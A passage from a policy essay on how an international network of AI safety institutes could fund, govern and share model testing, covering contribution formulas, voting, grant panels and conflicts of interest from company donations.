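Grants can make sharing worthwhile if they are conditional on it, but the money matters most to the members with the least to share. A grant of $500,000 could transform a small institute's work. For the British institute, it would be less than 1 percent of the annual budget, too little to justify angering a developer. The fund could therefore buy complete logs from tests of open models, but not the release of a confidential British or American result.

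Regular repeat tests are still worth funding, because they would give institutes the evidence they need to rely on one another's work. The best precedent, the mutual recognition of measurement laboratories, also depends on well-funded national institutions. Britain plans to spend £131 million on its National Measurement System in 2026/27, more than twice the planned budget for its AI institute. Most of the measurement budget presumably pays for measurement rather than recognition.

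### Who would control the fund

In 2024, Adan and colleagues proposed that contributions be voluntary at first. If the Network became a more formal body, it could base each member's payment on its gross domestic product (GDP), as some international organisations do. Members would then have to decide whether to count France's GDP twice, since both France and the EU have seats. Equal payments would avoid that question, but for a $5 million fund each member would owe $500,000, which is trivial for Britain but may be a lot for Kenya.

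If contributions to a shared fund were based on GDP, the United States would pay the most. If votes were proportional to payments, it would also have the most control over a fund meant partly to help other countries test American models. It could threaten to stop paying if it disliked a project, and Congress might cut the contribution in any year. Equal votes would protect smaller members but give the largest contributors less reason to pay.

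Members could reduce this problem by agreeing on the purposes and conditions in advance and leaving individual grants to a small technical panel. Contributors would approve the total every three years but could not choose the recipients or block publication. An institute that received computing would keep it for the full three years, even if it published a result a contributor disliked. Each participant would also lead part of a test, as Adan and colleagues recommend in their 2026 study, so that institutes given money for computers also had a say in the scoring.

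Companies and charities could contribute too. Adan and colleagues accepted such funding in 2024, especially for particular projects, but wanted stronger transparency rules. HM Treasury said that OpenAI and Anthropic would support Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is meant to detect biological threats, with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. An institute that tests its donors' own models would be in a more awkward position, because a critical report could put its next batch of credits at risk. Companies should therefore give to the fund as a whole, without choosing which institute or test their contribution supports.

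Four or five of the ten members could start a three-year fund under the Network's opt-in practice without waiting for the rest to agree, then admit others that accept the same conditions. They would need to collect at least a year's costs in advance so that the secretariat could finish its work if a government stopped paying.
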